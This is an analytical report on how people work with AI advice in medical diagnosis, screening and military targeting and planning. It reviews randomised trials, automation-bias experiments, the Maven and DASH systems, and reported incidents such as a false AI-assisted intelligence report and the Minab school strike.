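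Diagnosis of the second kind is a knowledge-intensive task, meaning that making the decision and checking it both require specialist knowledge. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that this is why detection software has helped doctors more reliably than chatbots have. The trials Sánchez reviewed did not test this explanation, so it remains a hypothesis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* offers some support, reporting that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

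A doctor who can't redo the AI's reasoning can catch an error only with independent evidence, such as a biopsy, an older scan or the opinion of a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer. The Scottish screening reviewers had such evidence in the earlier mammograms, which Mia could not access.

An AI's explanation is not an independent check on its answer, because the same model produced both. A model that gives the wrong diagnosis can still write a convincing paragraph linking it to the symptoms. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, warn that a well-written answer can make a difficult case seem settled even when information is missing. An explanation is useful to the extent that the doctor can compare it with something else. Anyone can look up whether a patient's potassium was high, but judging whether high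 potassium points to a particular disease requires knowledge of that disease.

Some chatbot output is easy to check because a doctor can confirm it by opening the patient's file. Scientific American describes ChatEHR, a Stanford tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record. One physician reported that it found critical information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a diagnosis.

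### Physicians with chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Across four randomised trials, results changed as models and ways of working changed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave physicians ordinary access to ChatGPT. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), much the same team moved from diagnosis to treatment and other next steps. Everett and colleagues then reused the diagnostic cases with their customised model. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested a newer model on kidney disease.

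| Trial | Model | Participants | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, management | GPT-4 | 92 physicians | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Everett | Customised GPT-4 | 70 physicians | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% |
| Bentegeac | GPT-5 | 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first three rows show the share of available points. The last row shows how often the right diagnosis was among the three a participant could name. Only the first and third trials used the same cases and scoring, so only those two rows should be compared with each other.

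#### Access to a better diagnostician

In the first trial, physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Everyone could use Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use ChatGPT.

Physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (interval 2 to 30). That estimate is rough because it is based on three runs of the model.

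The model alone diagnosed better than these physicians, but they hardly gained from using it. The trial did not test why. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, whereas the researchers had refined the one they used for the model alone. Barone and colleagues describe a later analysis of the chat logs that gives some evidence against this explanation. Some physicians pasted in the whole case and others typed short searches, but no approach was associated with higher scores. The physicians may also have read correct answers without recognising them, as we would expect if expert advice is difficult to check.

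#### Decisions without one right answer

In the management trial, physicians decided what to do next for a patient, for example after a scan happened to show a lump in the lung. The best plan may be an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to return, or repeated scans for someone with a short life expectancy. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

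Advice may have helped more here because a forgotten consideration is easier to recognise than a correct diagnosis. A doctor who reads that the patient might miss a follow-up appointment can usually tell whether that matters. But the scoring also favoured long answers, because graders gave points for every reasonable item and took none away for wrong ones. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that physicians with the AI may have scored better just by writing more. Physicians could have spent the extra two minutes on useful thought or on checking the model's text.

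#### A different way of working

Everett and colleagues changed the workflow, not the underlying model, by having the AI compare its assessment with the physician's. Physicians improved whether they saw the AI's view before or after forming their own, and the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The 90% for the AI alone is roughly its median score. The AI's mean was 87%, which is fairer to compare with the physicians' means of 85% and 82%.

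The cases, the scoring and the AI's own performance were nearly the same as in the first trial, so Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the gain. But two other things had changed. In their trial, 39% of the physicians used such tools weekly, compared with 16% in the first. Their figure of 75% without AI also came from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so part of that group's improvement could come from reconsidering the case.

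The published version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, shows how much the AI's second opinion depended on the physician's first. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor could easily mistake their own idea, repeated by the AI, for confirmation. Even so, the second opinion raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

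Seeing the AI's view first raised scores on those two parts of the task by 8.9 points. This fits Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's explanation when they read it before forming their own judgement. Deferring helps when the AI is right about nine times in ten, but the same workflow could do harm with a weaker model or on unfamiliar cases.

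#### Specialists who rejected right answers

Bentegeac and colleagues show most clearly where the benefit of AI advice is lost. Participants in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. In 178 responses, the participant was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these, a RAIR of 0.48. Three-quarters of the participants were kidney specialists, so even a group with mostly specialist training failed to recognise or accept about half of the right answers.

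Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to be all the right first answers in the AI group, including those GPT-5 agreed with, so the result doesn't show how well participants rejected wrong advice.

The gain over the control group may also be larger than it would be in a hospital, because the controls had no reference sources. The AI group's first answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 37% for the controls, perhaps because some participants put less effort into an answer they knew they could change.

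#### Training, live advice and explanations

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the largest gain, from a trial in Pakistan of 60 physicians who had taken a course on using language models. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, those with access to a model scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. Training may have helped, but all the participants had received it, so the trial cannot separate its effect from the model's. The low score without the model also left more room to improve than the American physicians had.

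*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant in a setting closer to an ordinary appointment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In some, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's final three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. Assisted consultations took about 11% longer. The doctors had no other references in either condition.

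The assistant also ran unseen during the unassisted consultations, which let the researchers measure how often doctors made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who couldn't see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 39% of the time, compared with 56% for doctors who could. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the comparison is a useful warning about other studies, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have reached the same diagnosis without it.

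Explanations can help experts who have something to check them against. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses added 2.5, but neither gain was significant.

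The step-by-step reasoning did not make wrong answers noticeably more persuasive. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw this reasoning and 25% to 31% when they saw the plain answer. With the ranked list, they accepted a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. These rates come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the formats were not all wrong on the same cases. The step-by-step version was also right slightly more often. When Spitzer and colleagues included only cases where the formats were all right or all wrong, its advantage was no longer significant.

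### What wrong advice does

The trials above mostly used a model that was better than the doctors, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the model fails. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied good and bad predictions separately in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were that the patient was heading for an emergency.

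Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predicted percentage chance of an emergency, AI annotations that marked relevant data, both, or neither. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to the others.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A loss above 100% makes sense if performance is measured as the gap between participants' concern for emergency patients and their concern for other patients. Suppose participants without AI rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4. A 100%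 loss closes it, and a 120% loss means participants are slightly more concerned about the patients in no danger than about those in danger.

The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants without AI found easy. By the team-accuracy formula, such differences allow a gain in accuracy, but here the misleading predictions eliminated the human advantage. Adding annotations to the prediction hardly changed the ratings, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the solid red bar that displayed the prediction overwhelmed everything else.

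The difficulty of checking advice can't fully explain this result, because the evidence against the AI was on the same screen and participants could use that evidence well when they worked alone. A single bold number may have influenced how they read the rest of the screen. However, the study mostly shows how students behave, since 12 nurses are too few to tell whether experience protects against the effect.

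#### Testing good and bad performance separately

Morey and colleagues recommend that hospitals buying such software test staff and AI together, on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and keep the results for each kind of case separate. They call this Joint Activity Testing.

An average gain can hide serious harm. Suppose two-thirds of an AI's predictions are of the best kind, with the reported 60% gain, and one-third are of the most misleading kind, with the reported 108% loss. The average would be a 4% gain. A hospital that saw only this average might adopt the software, even though its nurses could no longer tell who was in danger in a third of cases.

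Testing this way is slower and more expensive than testing the software alone. It also requires examples of the AI's worst mistakes, which may be hard to find before it is in wide use. Morey and colleagues therefore doubt that correcting each failure found in testing makes a system safe, and argue for helping staff to recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

#### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

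*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of how wrong chatbot advice affects physicians' diagnoses. The trial's results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

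Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, physicians who received it scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so being free to ignore the advice did not protect them.

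Because the trial had no group without AI and no group without training, it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, or whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. The AI was also wrong on half of its cases, which is an unusually high error rate.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general and a traffic light for each recommendation, with the colour based on the average rating given by three models from other families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

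The traffic light gives the doctor a partly independent second opinion and takes almost no time to use. But it may have looked more effective than it would be in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in the advice and the other models weren't particularly likely to share them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may well make the same one, since the errors of different networks overlapped heavily in Steyvers and colleagues' image experiment.

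#### Wrong marks and missing marks

Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead radiologists. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

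AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 10 breast-screening readers in the British health service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so this isn't an estimate for routine screening. But it points to a weakness in any review that starts only when the AI marks something, because nothing prompts the reader to check an unmarked scan.

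Wrong automated advice affected patients well before chatbots existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that misread heart tracings as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

### AI in real care

A large trial in Kenya found clinicians ignoring AI advice that was mostly good, whereas laboratory researchers worry mainly about people agreeing with wrong advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult, provided the care. The researchers randomly assigned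 about half of the 103 officers to use an AI that read their notes during the appointment and raised a red alert when it found a serious problem.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result favoured the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The true effect of the AI could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

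Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. The difference may reflect better care, or partly better notes, since the AI responded to what the officers wrote. The median appointment lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the AI cost about four US cents per patient.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues deliberately added no incentive or enforcement, so the trial measures how busy staff respond when they are free to use or dismiss the advice.

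Written cases avoid most of the difficulties of this trial. Somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, selected the relevant facts and made sure that a right answer exists, so a better answer directly raises the score. In the Kenyan clinics, about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, so a better decision would often have made no visible difference within two weeks. The researchers report that detecting modest effects on rare events such as hospital admission or death would require more than 100,000 patients.

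#### Cancer screening and colonoscopy

AI has its strongest record in tasks where it marks a location on an image. MASAI, a Swedish trial summarised by Sánchez, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

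Extra detections could include cancers that would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted the cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the lighter workload led to many more missed tumours. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

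The Scottish project used AI only to prompt an extra review, which added work and could increase but not reduce the number of cancers found. MASAI used AI to change how mammograms were read, which reduced the work. In both, a human reader could look at the suspicious area and order further tests, which provided independent evidence before anyone treated the woman for cancer.

In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used detection software and 40.4% when they did not. A second trial, with 1,058 patients, found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1% with the software. Most of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas, and neither trial followed patients long enough to see whether fewer of them developed bowel cancer.

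#### Predictions about hospital patients

Predictions of how a patient will do give clinicians nothing to inspect, and results for them are less consistent. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* (2025) describes a study in which a model and more than 500 emergency nurses predicted which patients the hospital would need to admit. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, over almost 47,000 visits. Combining their predictions brought no improvement. This is one of the few comparisons in real care between partners of nearly equal accuracy, but the nurses did not work with the model's advice, so the study tested combined predictions rather than joint decisions.

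Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a more encouraging system, CONCERN, which uses nurses' notes to warn that a patient may be getting worse. It shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by 7.5%. Staff who receive a warning can examine the patient themselves.

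Checking individual patients still may not reveal that a system is poor overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor on a ward sees the false alarms and may learn to ignore them, but cannot count the cases the model missed. Counting those requires comparing its predictions with the outcomes of thousands of patients.

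### Loss of unaided skill

Checking an AI takes skill, which regular use of AI might weaken. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly in doctors. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced detection software for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

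In colonoscopies done without AI, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant and remained after adjustment for other factors. One plausible explanation is that the doctors had come to wait for the box the AI draws on the screen and searched less carefully when it was missing.

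The study was not randomized and covered only six months. The mix of patients may have changed, or staff may have chosen different patients for procedures without AI once the software was available. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or only a habit of attention, which might return after a few weeks of working without AI.

If the effect is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the software. The gains with detection software in the two colonoscopy trials, 9 and 14 points, were larger than this loss, but they come from other hospitals, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A hospital where the software always runs might still benefit overall. But its doctors would be less prepared for a breakdown, and perhaps for the growths that the software misses. Hospitals could monitor how well doctors perform on their own by scheduling some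 procedures without AI and tracking the detection rate, though those patients would go without the software's help.

Chatbots could have a similar effect on diagnosis, but none of the trials described here followed physicians long enough to find out. The longest sessions with written cases lasted little more than an hour.

### Should the AI decide alone?

If an AI's accuracy drops whenever a doctor takes part, some patients might do better without the doctor. In the first diagnostic trial, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it. GPT-5 alone beat the kidney specialists it assisted by about 20 points, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. Doctors are usually kept involved to catch the AI's mistakes, but in the trials with planted errors, they missed many.

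Sánchez describes autonomous software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, with no specialist reviewing its results at the clinic, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. These results met the targets the American regulator had set in advance.

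Clinicians had already interviewed the patients in the written cases and decided which details to include, so a high score on those cases doesn't show that a model could have collected the details itself. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician. Newer systems do some of this interviewing and selection in simulations. Barone and colleagues report that AMIE, a conversational medical AI, made management decisions at least about as well as 21 primary care physicians across 100 simulated cases with several visits each. But a simulated patient has a rash they forgot to mention, or a relative who contradicts their story, only if someone writes that into the case.

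Models also do less well against doctors as tests become more realistic. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat the human comparison group in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. Many of those studies tested older models, so the share may have risen. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases and found them weakest at differential diagnosis, which means listing everything that might explain the symptoms. A model that names the right disease in most cases can therefore still fail to mention a dangerous alternative that a doctor should rule out.

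Another reason for caution is that a fault in widely used software can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, as happened with the sepsis model, whereas a doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients. Removing the doctor would also remove a source of independent evidence, even if doctors use that evidence imperfectly.

These objections are much weaker for eye screening than for general diagnosis. The software checks a standard photograph for one disease, and researchers can measure its error rate on people like those it will screen. An eye specialist can examine anyone it flags, so a false alarm need not lead to treatment. The main danger is a false all-clear, which would affect about 13 of every 100 people who have the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on the care those people would otherwise get. A clinic with an eye specialist on site has a better alternative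 than one whose patients would wait months for an appointment or never have their eyes checked.

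## Military planning and targeting at speed

A commander who approves an air strike has rarely seen the target and depends on information that several people and computer systems have already interpreted, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's warning can usually examine the patient. The US military uses the term "kill chain" for the sequence from intelligence to the launch of a weapon.

### From sensor to commander

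Suppose a satellite photographs a building on the coast. An analyst identifies it as a naval headquarters and enters that in a database. Software combines the entry with other records and puts the building on a list of recommended targets. Staff officers review the list, and a commander approves the strike.

At each step the information gets shorter and looks more certain. The photograph becomes a label, and the label becomes a line on a list, often without the analyst's doubts or the date of the picture. Somebody could still catch a mistake at any point:

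| Step | What could reveal a mistake | How haste removes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | A newer photograph | Nobody orders one |
| Analyst | Going back to the original images or documents | The analyst has a chatbot interpret them |
| AI summary or target list | A warning that a record is old or conflicts with another | The list gives each conclusion without its date or source |
| Staff | A fresh look at the evidence by imagery specialists, lawyers or experts on civilian harm | Everyone reads the same list |
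| Commander | Asking the staff how they know | There are too many targets to ask about each one |

Having several reviewers helps most when they use different evidence. Suppose an analyst has mislabelled a building, and each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing. If those chances are independent, all five will miss the mistake only about 3% of the time. If all five read the same database entry and nobody looks at the building, they will tend to miss the mistake together, and five reviews may be little better than one.

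Standard report formats can also weaken checking. An officer who receives a report in the usual format can find each fact quickly, and may assume that the analyst followed the usual procedure. AI can now produce a report in that format in seconds, even if no one followed the procedure.

The main American system for assembling targets is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Maven merges more than 150 data sources and is used between the first intelligence and the later reviews. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, but they give no error rates for either group.

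In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Officials told Bloomberg that before the US attacked Iran in February 2026, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that planners had only days to assess and approve the targets. If one commander had approved 1,000 targets over three 12-hour days, they would have had about two minutes for each. A large headquarters can divide the work, but then fewer people see how the whole list was made.

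### How cadets and civilians treated advice

The decision to accept or reject advice about an object's identity is one part of the chain that is simple enough to study in an experiment. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had taken the same test three years earlier.

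The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. For the comparison with cadets, the researchers kept only civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

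Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, but made the advice right or wrong at random. They measured automation bias and algorithm aversion only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by eye.

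| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice (paper's tables) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer after advice (paper's text) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

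The paper's tables and text give different rates for changing an answer, with no explanation, so neither set is safe to quote alone. In both, cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than civilians.

The results on wrong advice are more solid. The adjusted figures of 18.2% and 8.3% describe the risk better than the 9.0% and 3.9%, which include trials where the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. By either measure, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often.

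The aversion figures are much harder to interpret. Advice was right in about half of the trials, so the 45% of all trials counted as aversion would be about 90% of those with correct advice. It is hard to believe that people refused help they needed that often. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice should have contradicted them only about a quarter of the time. The number of trials also matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the first answer. The figures therefore probably include many trials in which participants were already right and kept their answer. If so, they can't support the paper's conclusions that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms and that aversion was more common than automation bias.

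The civilians' practice score of 52% is close to chance. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to defend a first answer, so the cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they could do the task. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy and still found a difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%, compared with 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. Civilians of the same age did not respond significantly to either description. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but in this experiment the description did not indicate how accurate the adviser was. A reassuring label on a poor system could mislead officers who have learned to look for evidence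 of testing.

The researchers suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results. Their experiment can't establish this, because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use. The cadets were 72% men and studied at one American institution, whereas the civilians were 43% men and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets also knew more about AI, but knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in the comparison of the two groups.

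The results are harder to generalize from cadets to a wartime headquarters, because the participants were students who worked alone identifying pictures and faced no consequences for mistakes. The experiment also measured only one kind of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. It could not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because a system gave no warning.

### The Air Force's planning trials

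In 2025, the US Air Force ran three trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software developers built AI tools to help plan operations. The Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times as fast in the first trial without adding mistakes.

In DASH-2, staff and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about 8 seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helps run the wider programme, described subtle mistakes, such as overlooking the sensor needed in particular weather. A reviewer needs expertise to spot such mistakes. He said developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and he expected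 later versions to make fewer errors. But he said a person would still have to check the plans and make the decision for the foreseeable future.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable account, describing the software as about as accurate as people. It adds that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be true if the staff's plans also had faults, but neither gives an error rate for the staff.

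Tools this fast shift the work from writing plans to checking them. Two developers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at a minute each would take one person 100 hours. Even checking ten plans could take longer than writing a few. The staff wrote a plan about every five minutes. If checking one takes half that time, checking ten takes about 27 minutes, longer than the staff spent writing three of their own. They could check only the most promising plans, but if the software selects those, the staff never see the rest.

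In the DASH-3 experiment, 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those by military staff from the US, Canada and Britain, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The staff took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90% faster.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, listed several reasons for caution. The problems deliberately took participants outside their training. Most of them knew air operations, but one task was to protect a disabled Navy ship. They had about 20 pages of new briefing material to absorb and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers intentionally put them under stress. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company behind the best tool had reworked the briefing's spreadsheets and text so that its software could use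 them. None of the six tools was ready for operations, and proposing plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out.

The 97% is also the figure for the best of six tools, which the Air Force could identify only after seeing the results, while the 48% covers all the human plans together. A fairer comparison would test the same tool again on new problems. Still, the gap is very large. Ohlund's caveats make the 48% a poor guide to how staff ordinarily plan, but it may be a reasonable one to how they plan when they are tired and the problems are unfamiliar, as happens in war.

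#### No score for the combined team

Neither trial produced a published score for people and AI working together. The Department of War says the final DASH-2 demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools, but it gives no separate accuracy figure for the second group. The DASH-3 percentages compare the tool's plans with the staff's. The trials therefore can't show whether a joint decision would have been better than the AI's own, which is the test for synergy.

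A staff that submitted every plan from the best DASH-3 tool unchanged would have been right 97% of the time. To do better, reviewers would have to find the 3% that were bad without replacing too many good plans with worse ones. They can be strict, since the tool can quickly replace a rejected plan. But a reviewer who sees only one bad plan in 33 may stop looking carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

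That is a weak argument for preferring a worse tool. If 30% of a tool's plans are bad and reviewers catch four out of five of those, about 8% of the plans that go forward without correction are still bad. With the better tool, only 3% are bad even if nobody reviews them. The case for human review depends on how serious the remaining mistakes are and whether people can recognise them.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

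According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story that relies on unnamed sources, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran in spring 2026. It did so because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relay reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined it with public information and secret signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it to officers, who treated it like any other report.

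The second use of AI made a chatbot's guess look like an analyst's assessment of the sources, though it added no evidence. Later readers therefore had less reason to ask for the manifest. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that the analyst had used AI and found the mistake, but by then military aircraft were in the air.

Much of this remains uncertain. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the analyst had used a commercial or government chatbot, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Outlets relaying the story differ on how many sources support the claim that armed personnel were ready to board. *Hindustan Times* attributes that claim to two sources and the move to intercept the ship to four, whereas Ynet attributes both to all four. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about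 how China would have reacted.

Officials told CNN that the US government has no single standard for checking information from AI before using it in operations. Veteran intelligence officials also worried that younger analysts may trust these tools too easily. The West Point experiment can't show whether they do, because it compared young cadets with young civilians and included no experienced officers.

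### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian authorities reported 175 deaths, including those of 168 schoolgirls, according to Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*.

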